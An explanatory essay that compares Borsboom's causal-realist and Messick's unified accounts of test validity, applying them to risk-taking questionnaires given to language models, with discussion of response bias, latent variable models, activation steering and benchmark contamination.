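# Causal-realist and unified views of test validity applied to language models

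## What it means to ask whether a test of a language model is valid

In psychology, a test is valid, roughly, if it measures what its makers want it to measure. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to make this definition precise. The argument now matters outside psychology because researchers give psychological questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treat the results as descriptions of the models' character.

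One example is the risk-taking questionnaire that Blais and Weber (2006) presented in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*. It has 30 short descriptions of risky activities, such as "Taking a weekend sky-diving class", from five areas of life: ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each activity, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), and the researcher adds up the ratings within each area. Higher sums count as more risk-taking.

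This questionnaire is easy to give to a language model. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), the researchers sent models a short prompt with the 1-to-7 scale, an instruction to reply with a single number, and an activity such as "Taking some questionable deductions on your income tax return". Because a model's output varies from run to run, they sent every item ten times and averaged the numbers, then averaged over the items in each area.

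Suppose Model A scores 2.4 for financial risks and Model B scores 4.1. Is Model B more of a risk-taker? It has no income and files no tax return, so it isn't obvious what its 4.1 is a rating of. Blais and Weber note that most human respondents will not have been in every situation on the list either, but people can rate activities they have never tried because they can at least picture themselves there.

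### Items, scores and reliability

An item is a single question or task in a test, and a score is the number the researcher computes from the answers. The attribute is the property the researcher wants to measure, here risk-taking. The construct is the theoretical concept researchers use to describe an attribute. They can define a construct, write items for it and publish norms for it even if nothing in the respondents corresponds to it.

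Even in humans, "risk-taking" may not be a single attribute. When Blais and Weber gave the questionnaire to 359 people, the variation within a person across the five areas was about seven times as large as the variation between people. Someone who bungee jumps off bridges may be careful with money. Blais and Weber suspect that the stable trait is a person's attitude to risk as they perceive it, and that much of the difference between areas comes from how dangerous each activity looks to that person.

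Reliability is the degree to which scores reflect something systematic and not chance. Researchers can check it by giving the test twice, or by seeing whether the items correlate, so that respondents who rate one activity high tend to rate the others high. Reliability is easy to mistake for validity, and language models show why the mistake is serious.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. Their main personality test contains items in both directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. If the trait drives the answers, respondents who give high numbers to the worry items should give low numbers to the calm ones. If respondents differ mostly in a general leaning towards high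 or low numbers (a response bias), both sets of ratings should rise and fall together. Write σ_θ² for the variance of the trait across respondents and σ_b² for the variance of the bias. In the model that Meyer and colleagues use, the covariance between a respondent's average rating on the worry-type items and on the calm-type items is

σ_b² − σ_θ²

so the sign alone shows which of the two varies more. Among 20,993 people the correlation for neuroticism was −0.82. Among the 56 models it was +0.68. Over the five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, against 9–16% in people.

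Of the 56 models in their panel, 46 were small open-source models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models showed less bias. The figure may therefore overstate the problem for the strongest current systems. But the risk questionnaire has no safeguard against even a moderate bias. On every item, a higher rating counts as more risk-taking, and the researcher adds the ratings. A model that consistently favours high numbers would get a high risk-taking score, its ratings would agree across items, and a retest a week later would give the same score.

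### The measurement equation

Psychologists usually write the link between attribute and answers as a statistical model with a latent variable in it, an unobserved variable that the modeller uses to explain the answers to several items at once. In the notation of Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, the simplest version is

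X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

X_i is the respondent's answer to item i, and ξ (xi) is the respondent's position on the latent variable. The intercept α_i is the expected answer when ξ = 0. The loading λ_i is how many points the expected answer rises when ξ rises by one unit; formally, it is Cov(X_i, ξ) / Var(ξ). The residual ε_i is the combined effect of everything else that affected this answer.

As a made-up example, suppose ξ is 0 for the average respondent and the sky-diving item has α = 3 and λ = 1.2. Respondents at ξ = 1 should then average 4.2 on the item, and those at ξ = −1 should average 1.8. An item with λ = 0 would carry no information about ξ.

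Researchers can't observe ξ, so they can check the equation only for several items together. If the residuals are independent of ξ and of each other, then the covariance of two different items i and j must equal λ_i·λ_j·Var(ξ), and the items must be unrelated among respondents who share the same ξ. With ξ scaled to variance 1, four items give six covariances and only four loadings to account for them, so the equation can fail. If it doesn't, researchers say that the model fits.

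A model can fit the data well even if ξ is not a real property of the respondents. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) cites a demonstration in which people toss several coins and a researcher records each toss as the answer to an item. The resulting data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for yes-or-no items, although there is no coin-tossing ability for the latent variable to represent. Good fit also doesn't establish what kind of thing ξ would be if it did exist. For example, covariances alone cannot distinguish five continuous personality factors from six distinct types of person.

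ξ could also be the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found. If models differed only in how strongly they tend to choose high numbers, the equation above would fit well, with sizeable loadings, on a questionnaire where every item is scored in the same direction. ξ would then stand for something real, but it would be this tendency rather than risk-taking. The researcher chooses the name "risk-taking", and the equation fits equally well whatever ξ is called.

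### Two answers

Before 1950 psychologists mostly judged a test by how well its scores correlated with some outcome. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates, as Shaw and Crisp recount in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (2011). For something like anxiety, it is hard to name an outcome to check the scores against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed defining such a construct by its lawlike relations to other constructs and to observations. Samuel Messick then treated construct validity as the only kind and included the consequences of testing in it, first in *Validity* (1987) and most influentially in a 1989 handbook chapter. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, objected that theorists had focused on meaning and correlation, when the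 question is whether the attribute being measured exists and causes differences in test scores.

Borsboom and his co-authors defend the causal-realist view that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in scores. Messick's unified view is that validity is the degree to which evidence and reasons, including evidence about consequences, support the interpretation and use of scores.

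Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, points out that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a yes-or-no property of the test itself, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw from scores, and one that comes in degrees. In the earlier example, where Model A scored 2.4 and Model B scored 4.1, a causal realist wants to know whether models have such a thing as risk-taking, and whether a difference in it produced the 1.7-point gap. A follower of Messick first wants to know what somebody proposes to do with the scores. Using them to describe how models fill in questionnaires needs little support, but using them to decide which model may trade with a client's savings needs a great deal, including some idea of what happens if the decision is wrong.

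### What a researcher can read and change in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text it processes. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The model is a stack of layers. At each token position, it passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own result to this running total.

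After its last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can sample one token and treat it as the answer, or look at the probabilities directly. If a model puts 0.5 on "2", 0.3 on "3" and 0.2 on "4" after a risk item, its expected rating is 2.7. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, take all their results from the likelihoods of answer tokens, which reveals small shifts and removes the randomness of sampling. The most probable number may differ from what the same model would write in a full reply, so the choice of method is part of the test.

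We can't look up the probability that a given person answers "4" today. To find out, we would have to repeat the item many times and erase the person's memory in between. Borsboom and colleagues mention this imaginary procedure in their 2003 paper to show that psychologists can't test their assumptions about the individual respondent. Erasing memory between items is routine with language models, and Meyer and colleagues put every item to every model in a fresh context, with no trace of the items before it.

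Researchers have three main ways to change a model's answers. Prompting changes only the text that goes in, for instance by placing "You are a cautious investor" before the questionnaire. Fine-tuning is further training, on examples of risky choices for instance, and it changes the weights, so the effect stays when the prompt is gone. Activation steering leaves both prompt and weights alone and adds a fixed vector (a steering vector) to the activations while the model runs. The usual recipe for such a vector is to record activations under two contrasting conditions, say descriptions of a risk-seeking and of a risk-averse person, and to subtract one average from the other. In the procedure of Kocielnik and colleagues, the residual stream h at the chosen layers becomes

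h′ = h + d·s·v

where v is the steering vector scaled to length one, s is the standard deviation of the model's activations along v, and d is the dose. A negative d pushes the other way. They add the same vector at the same dose while the model rates risk items and, in separate runs, while it decides how many cards to turn over in a gambling task. That lets them compare what one internal change does to the model's self-report, meaning its answers to questions about itself, and to its choices.

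A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction, used to read a property off a model's activations without changing them. One might train a probe to tell activations recorded before risky choices from those recorded before cautious ones. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it when it answers. To find out whether the answers depend on that information, one has to interfere with it and see whether the answers change.

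This leaves open which view of validity research on language models needs, and what interventions add. Explaining why Model B answers 4.1 seems to require a claim about causes. Deciding whether Model B may handle money might not require one, if the score reliably predicted what the model does with money, but it is hard to trust such a prediction in new situations without knowing what produces it. As for interventions, nobody can raise a person's risk-taking by a fixed amount, keep everything else about the person the same, and check whether the questionnaire score changes accordingly. With a language model, a researcher can at least attempt this by fine-tuning or steering, but it is hard to know afterwards whether the intervention raised risk-taking or a tendency to answer 7.

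## The causal-realist view: the attribute must exist and cause the scores

The 2004 definition by Borsboom and colleagues has two conditions. A test has to meet both of them, and nothing more, to count as valid:

(a) the attribute exists, and

(b) differences in the attribute cause differences in the test scores.

Condition (a) rules out tests of attributes that don't exist. Coin tossers have no coin-tossing ability, so no record of their tosses can be a valid test of it, even though a latent variable model fits the record perfectly. Condition (b) rules out tests whose scores aren't caused by the attribute. Borsboom worked out the definition in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which gives the example of height and weight. The two correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, so we could guess people's heights fairly well by weighing them, but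 nobody would say that the scale measures height.

The second condition is only about differences. John's intelligence need not cause John's IQ score, as long as differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, which Borsboom considers a much weaker claim. The claim is also conditional. A metre stick is still valid for length if all the rods in the workshop are equally long, because it would show a difference if there were one.

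### Validity and validation

Messick treats validity as a judgement about evidence, but Borsboom argues that it is a property of the test, which the test has or lacks regardless of what anyone knows, much as a theory is true or false before anyone checks. Validation is the process of finding out whether a test is valid, so it belongs to epistemology (how we come to know things), whereas validity itself belongs to ontology (what exists and what it does).

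On this view, psychologists have mostly applied the word "validity" to research procedures. Asking people what they think of a test became "face validity", and checking whether it predicts something interesting became "predictive validity". Borsboom doesn't object to the procedures, but he argues that listing them doesn't tell us what they are meant to detect.

The two views differ on whether validity changes when the evidence does. Suppose a researcher has good evidence that a risk questionnaire works for language models, and a colleague then discovers a flaw in her study. Messick would say that her interpretation of the scores has become less valid, while Borsboom would say that the questionnaire's validity is unchanged and she has lost a reason to believe in it.

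Borsboom challenges the idea that only interpretations can be valid with a made-up test that has one item: write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, so the interpretation is valid, but the test isn't. A follower of Messick could object that the idea was meant for more interesting interpretations. Borsboom replies that those all have the form "test X measures attribute Y", and that calling such an interpretation valid is just calling it true. That seems right for claims about measurement, but it works less well for a claim such as "a model that scores above 4 should not trade", which can have good or bad support even though it isn't about measurement.

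### Reference instead of meaning, causes instead of correlations

Cronbach and Meehl wanted to define a construct by a set of lawlike relations, called its nomological network. Borsboom uses intelligence as an example. Suppose that, according to the network, intelligent people know more and commit fewer crimes. A researcher finds that an IQ test correlates at 0.5 with a test of general knowledge and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. The observed relations match the theoretical ones, and on this account construct validity consists in that match.

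He objects that far too many things fit the description. Conscientiousness might well go with more knowledge and less crime, but so might growing up in a rich family. Physicists may have theories precise enough to single out one quantity by its relations to all the others, but psychologists have what he calls "nomological sketchwork".

So Borsboom wants a word like "intelligence" to refer to something in the world, whether or not anyone can describe it well. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings, but both refer to Venus. If a construct got its meaning from the network and referred to nothing, "this test measures attitudes to nuclear energy" and "attitudes do not exist" could both be true, and Borsboom says he can't see how.

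On this account, a match between theory and data is still ordinary evidence. The theory survives a test when the correlations match its predictions, and a bad mismatch means that something is wrong somewhere.

Correlation also fails as a definition of validity because, in the social sciences, nearly everything correlates a little with everything else. If correlation were enough, every test would be slightly valid for every attribute. Even a perfect correlation would not make a test valid. Thunder sounds louder when the lightning is brighter, because both depend on how strong the discharge is and how far away it is. An instrument that records the loudness of thunder would let us predict the brightness of the flash almost without error, but it wouldn't measure brightness, because the brightness plays no part in producing the sound.

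### A theory of how people answer

On the causal-realist view, validity consists in a causal chain from attribute to score. Borsboom and colleagues therefore conclude in their 2004 article that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, and should stop concentrating on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

Borsboom thinks psychologists have done this in only a few areas. One is research on stages of child development, for which he cites work by Jansen and van der Maas. In the classic balance-scale task, a child looks at a beam with weights at various distances from the middle and predicts which side will go down. The youngest children compare only the number of weights. Older ones realise that distance matters as well, but when weight and distance favour different sides, they can't combine the two and have to guess. The most advanced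 children multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

With four weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 3 on the right, the products are 8 and 6, so the left side goes down. The youngest children get this right, but for the wrong reason. The older children who notice the conflict and guess often get it wrong. With three weights at distance 2 against two at distance 4 (6 against 8), the youngest children fail almost every time.

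The theory therefore predicts which mistakes each group will make, and even that more advanced children will do worse on certain items. If these patterns appear, we have good reason to think that the child's strategy produced the answers. We couldn't have learned that from a correlation between total scores and school grades, and the total score would be a poor guide to a child's stage.

Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that psychologists usually build a test before they model how the attribute produces the scores. His example is the Implicit Association Test, which its makers designed to detect unconscious racial preferences. People sort faces and words as fast as they can, and the score depends on how much slower they are when white faces share a category with negative words than when they share one with positive words. The makers published the test in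 1998 without a formal model of how a preference would produce this delay. By 2006 more than 420 papers had cited it. The first detailed modelling analysis appeared eight years after the test and suggested that the scoring was quite problematic.

He also criticizes the "Big Five" personality traits. Researchers arrived at the five by principal components analysis, which reduces many scores to a few weighted sums. A weighted sum can't cause the scores that went into it. When McCrae and colleagues tested a model in which five traits do cause the scores, the model didn't fit, and they concluded that something was wrong with the method they had used to test it.

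Similarly, researchers who give language models a human questionnaire usually collect scores before anybody has proposed how a model gets from the item "Taking a weekend sky-diving class" to the number 4.

### What makes "scores on X measure Y" true

The 2004 definition had a predecessor in *Validity and Truth* (2003), where Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh proposed that test X is valid for attribute Y if and only if the sentence "scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. This definition seems almost empty without an account of what "measure" means, and they found that theories of measurement differ on this. They applied three of these theories to the sentence "IQ scores measure intelligence".

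In the representational theory, measuring means assigning numbers that preserve the relations researchers can observe between people. IQ scores don't preserve these relations, because two people who solve different items can get the same total. Under this theory, the claim that IQ tests measure intelligence is therefore false, as are nearly all similar claims in psychology.

Classical test theory defines a person's "true score" as the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. If intelligence is simply the true score on the IQ test, then the claim that the test measures intelligence is true by definition, but by the same reasoning every test is valid for its own true score. If intelligence is instead something outside the test that the true score rises with, then measurement is just a kind of correlation, and a single test measures everything its true score correlates with.

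Latent variable theory is more demanding. In the version with one latent variable, the sentence is true if expected scores rise with intelligence and, among people of equal intelligence, do not vary systematically with anything else.

Borsboom and colleagues found no logical argument or empirical fact that forces a choice between these theories. To their surprise, they concluded that the meaning of validity is partly indeterminate and that Messick had been right to say it involves norms and values.

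In the preface to his dissertation, Borsboom writes that he no longer subscribes to this conclusion, and in a later chapter he argues that the theories agree more than they seem to. Representational theorists insist on experimental control, such as being able to lay rods end to end and check that their lengths add up. Anyone who can do this is intervening on a cause. But the cause may still exist where nobody can intervene, so it is more reasonable to require the causal relation but not experimental control. Latent variable theorists who read the model causally already require that relation. He thinks classical test theory, however, has no serious account of measurement.

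He keeps the requirements that the attribute be real and that differences in it cause differences in scores. The 2004 definition is in effect the formula from *Validity and Truth* with the meaning of "measure" specified. Someone who doesn't accept that measurement is causal can still return to the earlier version, which leaves that meaning open. The dissertation gives arguments against doing so, but no proof.

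### All or nothing

Making validity a yes-or-no matter has some odd results. Suppose a language model's rating of a risk item is

X = 0.2·ξ + 1.0·b + ε

where ξ is risk-taking, b is a general tendency to choose high numbers, and ε is noise. Let ξ and b be independent, each with variance 1. Risk-taking then contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance of the ratings, and the number tendency contributes 1. Less than 4% of the systematic variation comes from risk-taking, but differences in risk-taking do cause differences in ratings, so the item is valid for risk-taking. It is equally valid for the tendency to choose high numbers.

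Borsboom accepts results like this one. We can measure the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass, he says, and if a gardener has just mown half the lawn, the same test is also valid for the presence of lawnmowers. Likewise, he considers IQ tests valid for both intelligence and dyslexia. He separates the question of whether a test measures an attribute from the question of how well it does so. Psychometricians have good tools for the second, such as reliability coefficients and bias checks, but it makes no sense to ask how precisely a test measures intelligence if it doesn't measure intelligence at all.

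He also doubts that anyone could construct a scale of validity. Intelligence might account for more of the variance in one IQ test than in another, but the first test might be biased against women while the second is only noisier. It is unclear which test would be more valid, because there is no agreed way to weigh bias against noise.

This defence is consistent, but it makes "valid" a weaker claim than it sounds. If Model A scores 2.4 and Model B scores 4.1, we want to know whether risk-taking accounts for most of the gap. A test can be valid in Borsboom's sense even when risk-taking accounts for hardly any of the gap, so anyone using his definition has to ask separately each time how much the attribute contributes.

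### What counts as evidence

Critics can also object that the definition gives researchers very little practical guidance. Borsboom mostly agrees. He left evidence out of the definition on purpose, because philosophers of science have never agreed on criteria for when evidence is good enough, and a definition that depended on such criteria would be subject to the same disputes. He advises researchers to build validity into a test from the start by working out how the attribute produces answers before they write the items. He thinks a century of test construction has shown that it is very hard to find out afterwards where the scores come from.

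Borsboom says the strongest possible evidence that a test is valid would be precise control over both the difficulty of the items and a person's position on the attribute. In his example, a researcher can shift Mr Brown's attitude to the United Nations by just enough to raise his probability of a favourable answer from 0.90 to 0.92. Borsboom meant the example to show how far psychologists are from having such control. He also refused to make control a requirement, because on some theories intelligence is a fixed attribute that nobody could change, and it would be strange if that alone made it impossible to measure.

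### How many attributes qualify?

Some familiar scores clearly fail the definition. Researchers compute socio-economic status from things like salary, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's socio-economic status, but the status didn't cause the pay rise. Borsboom accepts that nobody measures socio-economic status. Researchers construct it as an index and choose its components by convention and usefulness.

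A score that fails the definition can still be useful. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, whose makers chose items for their power to predict psychiatric diagnoses, may predict them very well without measuring any single attribute. Borsboom points out that the best items for prediction differ from the best items for measurement. Items that measure the same attribute correlate with each other, so after the first few, each new one adds little to a prediction. A test maker who cares only about prediction will therefore look for items that correlate weakly with each other, and the resulting test will not measure a single attribute.

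He thinks the existence condition is easier to accept for ordinary psychological attributes than it sounds. People may dispute that intelligence exists, but few would dispute that differences in intelligence exist. He thinks even cartoon characters can meet the condition. We could rate how aggressive Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse are by counting their aggressive acts in a random five minutes of film. Their aggression is a human invention, but if Donald is more aggressive than Mickey across all their films, that difference will tend to produce a difference in the sample.

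The cartoon example makes condition (a) easier to meet, perhaps too easy. If an average over many behaviours counts as an existing attribute, then almost anything we can average exists, including a model's average rating over every risk item anyone could write. A stricter reader would require the attribute to explain the behaviours. Borsboom's other examples, especially intelligence, suggest that he usually means the stricter kind of attribute, but the cartoon example shows that the definition doesn't require it.

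His later work on mental disorders makes this problem more acute. In his network models, symptoms can cause each other directly. Insomnia makes a person tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and there may be no underlying depression that causes all of them. If depression is like this, a total symptom score looks more like an index than a measurement of a common cause.

This doesn't retract the 2004 definition, since one can hold it and still conclude that fewer questionnaires satisfy it than psychologists had hoped. In 2006 Borsboom was still arguing that a test maker should begin with a model of how the attribute relates to the scores. In *Primacy of theory?*, Ramminger and Jacobs call the 2004 definition an "early" concept of validity. It is less clear whether Borsboom would still defend its exact wording, and the network models are compatible with either answer.

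### The same starting point, a different conclusion

Borgstede, Buntins and Eggert, in *Clarifying the concept of validity*, also begin with the traditional idea that a valid test measures what it should measure, and conclude that psychometrics has no validity problem. They reject condition (a). In their view, an attribute only has to be well defined, and its definition depends on one's theory of measurement.

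Operationalism and representationalism both rule out a test that measures the wrong attribute. An operationalist defines intelligence as whatever number the test procedure produces, so the test can't fail to measure it. A representationalist starts from an observable relation, such as which of two stones goes down on a pair of scales, and tries to assign numbers that preserve it. If this succeeds, the numbers measure weight, because "weight" here means only that relation, and if it fails, they measure nothing.

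According to Borgstede and colleagues, people who ask about validity are really asking whether a technical term matches the everyday word. Physicists don't mind that "work" in mechanics has little to do with the everyday meaning of "work", and psychologists should mind equally little if "intelligence" in a well-fitting model differs from ordinary usage.

Their argument depends on allowing only these two theories of measurement. They count the Rasch model as a case of the second, so for them a good fit is enough to define an attribute. But the Rasch model also fits the coin tosses, and their account makes it hard to see why the tosses wouldn't measure an ability. A causal realist can easily explain that the tosses don't measure one because nothing about the tossers caused the differences in their scores.

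They have a point about names, though. Even if some property of language models causes differences in their risk ratings, whether it should be called "risk-taking" depends partly on how people use that word, which experiments on the models can't settle.

### The two conditions and the risk questionnaire

Before applying the conditions to Model A and Model B, we have to specify the attribute. Borsboom suspects that most validation research goes wrong at this step, because deciding what to measure is often harder than measuring it. Blais and Weber suspect that the stable trait in people is their attitude to risk as they perceive it. The choice matters because the two models could tolerate perceived danger equally and still give different ratings, if Model A treats a questionable tax deduction as very likely to be caught and Model B treats it as safe. We take the attribute to be tolerance of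 perceived danger.

Condition (a) then requires that models differ in this tolerance itself, not just in their ratings. The strict reading requires a property of the model that explains its choices in many situations, while the cartoon reading requires only that one model accepts more danger than another on average, across a wide range of choices.

Condition (b) requires that the difference in tolerance helps produce the difference in ratings. A theory like the one for the balance scale might go as follows. From the description of the activity, the model forms an internal estimate of the possible gain and the danger. Its tolerance determines how much the danger counts against the gain, and the result shifts probability towards higher or lower numbers.

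This is only a sketch, but it predicts that more tolerance will raise the ratings of dangerous activities and leave those of harmless ones, such as a walk in the park, about the same. A rival explanation, a general preference for high numbers, predicts that both will rise.

The thunder and lightning case has a counterpart here. Suppose a developer trains a model to sound careful when it talks about risky activities and, with separate examples, to choose carefully in gambling tasks. Across models given different amounts of this training, low ratings on the questionnaire would correlate with cautious gambling, perhaps very strongly, so a researcher could use the ratings to predict the gambling. But if the training had shaped the two through separate routes, the risk tolerance that affects the gambling would not have helped cause the ratings, and the questionnaire would not be a valid test of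 it under condition (b).

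## Messick's unified view: validity as support for interpreting and using scores

The questionnaire predicts how the separately trained models gamble, but it doesn't measure the risk tolerance behind their gambling. Under the standards American psychologists adopted in 1954, its makers could still have claimed one kind of validity for it.

Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, recounts that these standards listed four kinds of validity, each for a different aim of testing. Tests that sample a defined set of tasks, such as a history exam, needed content validity. Tests used to make forecasts needed predictive validity, and tests used as convenient substitutes for an accepted test needed concurrent validity. Tests used to infer unseen traits, such as anxiety, needed construct validity. A 1966 revision merged predictive and concurrent validity into criterion validity, where the criterion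 is the outcome or accepted measure that the scores should agree with.

Many test makers treated the remaining three kinds as alternatives. Some defended school achievement tests by their content, and others defended selection tests by their correlation with later performance. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called this view "fragmented and incomplete". If the three kinds can stand in for each other, a test maker can choose whichever is easiest to show.

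Shepard gives examples of how each kind of evidence can mislead when used alone. Arm length correlated with packing speed on an assembly line, but only because the examiners had seated people at a certain distance from the materials. Her example for content is the advanced placement exams that American pupils take for college credit. Their makers plan the content carefully, yet the multiple-choice parts turned out to be relatively easier for men and the essays relatively easier for women, which nobody could have discovered by reading the syllabus. Follow-up work on the history essays suggested that the quality of the writing explained the difference, but it remained unclear whether writing well is part of knowing history.

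Messick kept only construct validity, and counted content and correlations as evidence for it.

### Validity belongs to inferences

Messick's 1989 definition of validity covers both the inferences and the actions that people base on test scores. If Model B scored 4.1 and Model A scored 2.4, someone might infer that B tolerates more danger. Proposing that B therefore should not trade requires further support.

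Messick used "score" for almost any summary of consistent behaviour, whether of a person, an object or an institution. One of his examples is a school's dropout rate. His principles therefore apply to a language model's ratings even if the model has no mind. But anyone who interprets those ratings as a measure of the model's risk-taking still has to support that interpretation.

Because the definition includes "actions", a test's users also need evidence that acting on the scores does what they intend. Shepard considers a test meant to show which children are ready for kindergarten and which should wait a year. Its users need evidence that low scorers later do badly at school, and also that they do better after the extra year than they would have done without it. The comparative studies she cites found no academic benefit from waiting and some emotional harm. By the same reasoning, a firm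 that wants to bar high-scoring models from trading has to show both that those models take large risks and that clients do better with the models it uses instead, which might be so cautious that they leave the money in cash.

### The two-by-two table

Messick organised all this by crossing two distinctions. A tester can justify a test by evidence or by consequences, and can be justifying either an interpretation of the scores or a use of them. Here are the four cells, with the risk questionnaire filled in:

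| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity: do the data support reading 4.1 against 2.4 as a difference in risk-taking? | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility: do the scores predict how models handle clients' money, and is the test worth its cost? |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus value implications: what judgements come with the name "risk-taking"? | All of the above, plus social consequences: what happens once firms choose models by this score? |

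In the 1989 version, the bottom row contained only value implications and social consequences. Shepard worried that readers would infer that scientists first settle what a score means and then hand the result to people who care about values. The 1995 version has construct validity in every cell.

The value implications are perhaps the least obvious part. Shepard repeats an example of Messick's in which the same behaviour could be labelled "flexibility versus rigidity" or "confusion versus consistency". A name can also imply a theory. The publishers of one kindergarten test said it measured "developmental maturity", which suggests that a low-scoring child just needs time. But the test correlated at 0.61 with an intelligence test, almost as highly as with a set of developmental tasks (0.64). If it mostly measures what intelligence tests measure, teaching the child might help more than waiting.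 For a language model, the name "risk-taking" suggests a disposition that will affect the model's trading and that the developer should train away. If we called the same score "preference for high numbers", we would rewrite the questionnaire instead.

Messick thought a bad social consequence counts against the validity of a test's use only if it comes from a defect in the test. Suppose a bank rejects Model B because of its score of 4.1, and B's developer loses the contract. If B really does take more risks, the loss may be a policy problem, but the test measured B correctly. If B scored 4.1 only because it tends to choose high numbers, the loss comes from a defect in the test that the validators should have caught. Critics dispute whether even this limited role for consequences belongs under validity.

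### Six aspects of construct validity

Messick also divided construct validity into six aspects, which he was careful not to call types. They are a way to check that an argument for a test covers what it should.

The content aspect concerns whether the items are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts. Messick recommends choosing items based on what people do in the domain, for instance by analysing a job. Blais and Weber's 30 activities come from human life and include some, such as sky-diving, that a model never does. A job analysis for a model that works on software might suggest items about deleting files without a backup or running a script it hasn't read.

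The substantive aspect is about the process that produces the answers. The tester needs a theory of this process and evidence that respondents go through it. To get this evidence from people, Messick suggests asking them to think aloud, tracking their eye movements or timing their responses. A model can write out its reasoning before it gives a rating, but the written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the rating. The activations are closer to that computation, though harder to interpret.

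Under the structural aspect, how a researcher combines the answers should match how the attribute works. Adding up ratings lets low ones offset a high one. A model that rates five of the six financial items 1 and the sixth 7 gets the same total, 12, as a model that rates all six items 2, even though the 7 may be the most important rating for choosing a trader.

The generalizability aspect concerns how far a score's meaning extends across tasks, occasions and settings. If Model B's 4.1 drops to 2.5 when somebody rewords the items or translates them into German, the original score describes only B's answers to one set of English sentences. Similarly, a researcher who puts every item in a fresh context learns little about how the model would answer after an hour-long conversation about investments.

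For the external aspect, scores should correlate more with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence) than with measures of other constructs (discriminant evidence). A standard way to check both is to measure several traits, each with several methods. In a case Shepard mentions, people rated their peers on effort and on intelligence. The two ratings correlated at 0.66 and did not differ in how they related to independent measures of the two traits, so they probably reflected a general good or bad impression. For models, we could measure risk-taking and sociability, each with a questionnaire and a behavioural task. If the two questionnaires correlate at 0.7 and the two measures of risk-taking only at 0.1, the questionnaires mostly measure how models fill in questionnaires.

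The consequential aspect covers the wanted and unwanted effects of interpreting and using the scores. If banks start selecting models by this questionnaire, developers have a reason to train their models to give low ratings. They can do so without making the models more careful with money, and the scores will then mean less than before.

### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test fails to cover important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. He thinks every test has both problems to some degree.

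Both are common in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point to benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems have numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made only of such problems underrepresents mathematical ability because it leaves out awkward numbers, which Bean and colleagues consider a weak point of language models.

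Their example of irrelevant variance is GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school math word problems. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original problems, or close copies, were in their training data. Messick calls this kind of advantage construct-irrelevant easiness. Construct-irrelevant difficulty can also occur, for example when a model solves a problem but loses the mark because it didn't put the answer in the required format.

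Messick's definition of irrelevant variance explicitly includes response sets, so the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found is a clear example. In other cases, whether variance is irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct. If Model A rates the tax deduction low because it predicts that the tax office will notice, that is irrelevant variance in a test of tolerance for perceived danger, but not in a test of willingness to do dangerous things. Messick similarly points out that skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal.

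### Where causes come in

Messick cares about consequences, but he also shares Borsboom's interest in causes. His account of score meaning is causal in many places. He wants researchers to identify the mechanisms that lead people to their answers, and he describes constructs as explanatory concepts that account for test performance.

Messick thinks experiments are probably more illuminating than the correlations psychologists have mainly relied on. An experiment tests whether scores change as expected under a treatment. For example, teaching people a subject should raise their scores on a test of it. Fine-tuning a model on risky choices and then giving it the questionnaire again would be an experiment of this kind. Messick thinks the most illuminating evidence may come from directly studying the processes behind the answers. He would also have counted the balance-scale studies that Borsboom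 admires as good evidence for the substantive aspect.

Messick and Borsboom still disagree about what follows when this evidence is missing. Messick says validity doesn't require any one form of evidence, as long as convergent and discriminant findings support the meaning of the scores and the overall argument is compelling. On his view, such findings could give a risk questionnaire some validity even if nobody has a theory of how models answer it. For Borsboom, they are only clues to whether the questionnaire is valid.

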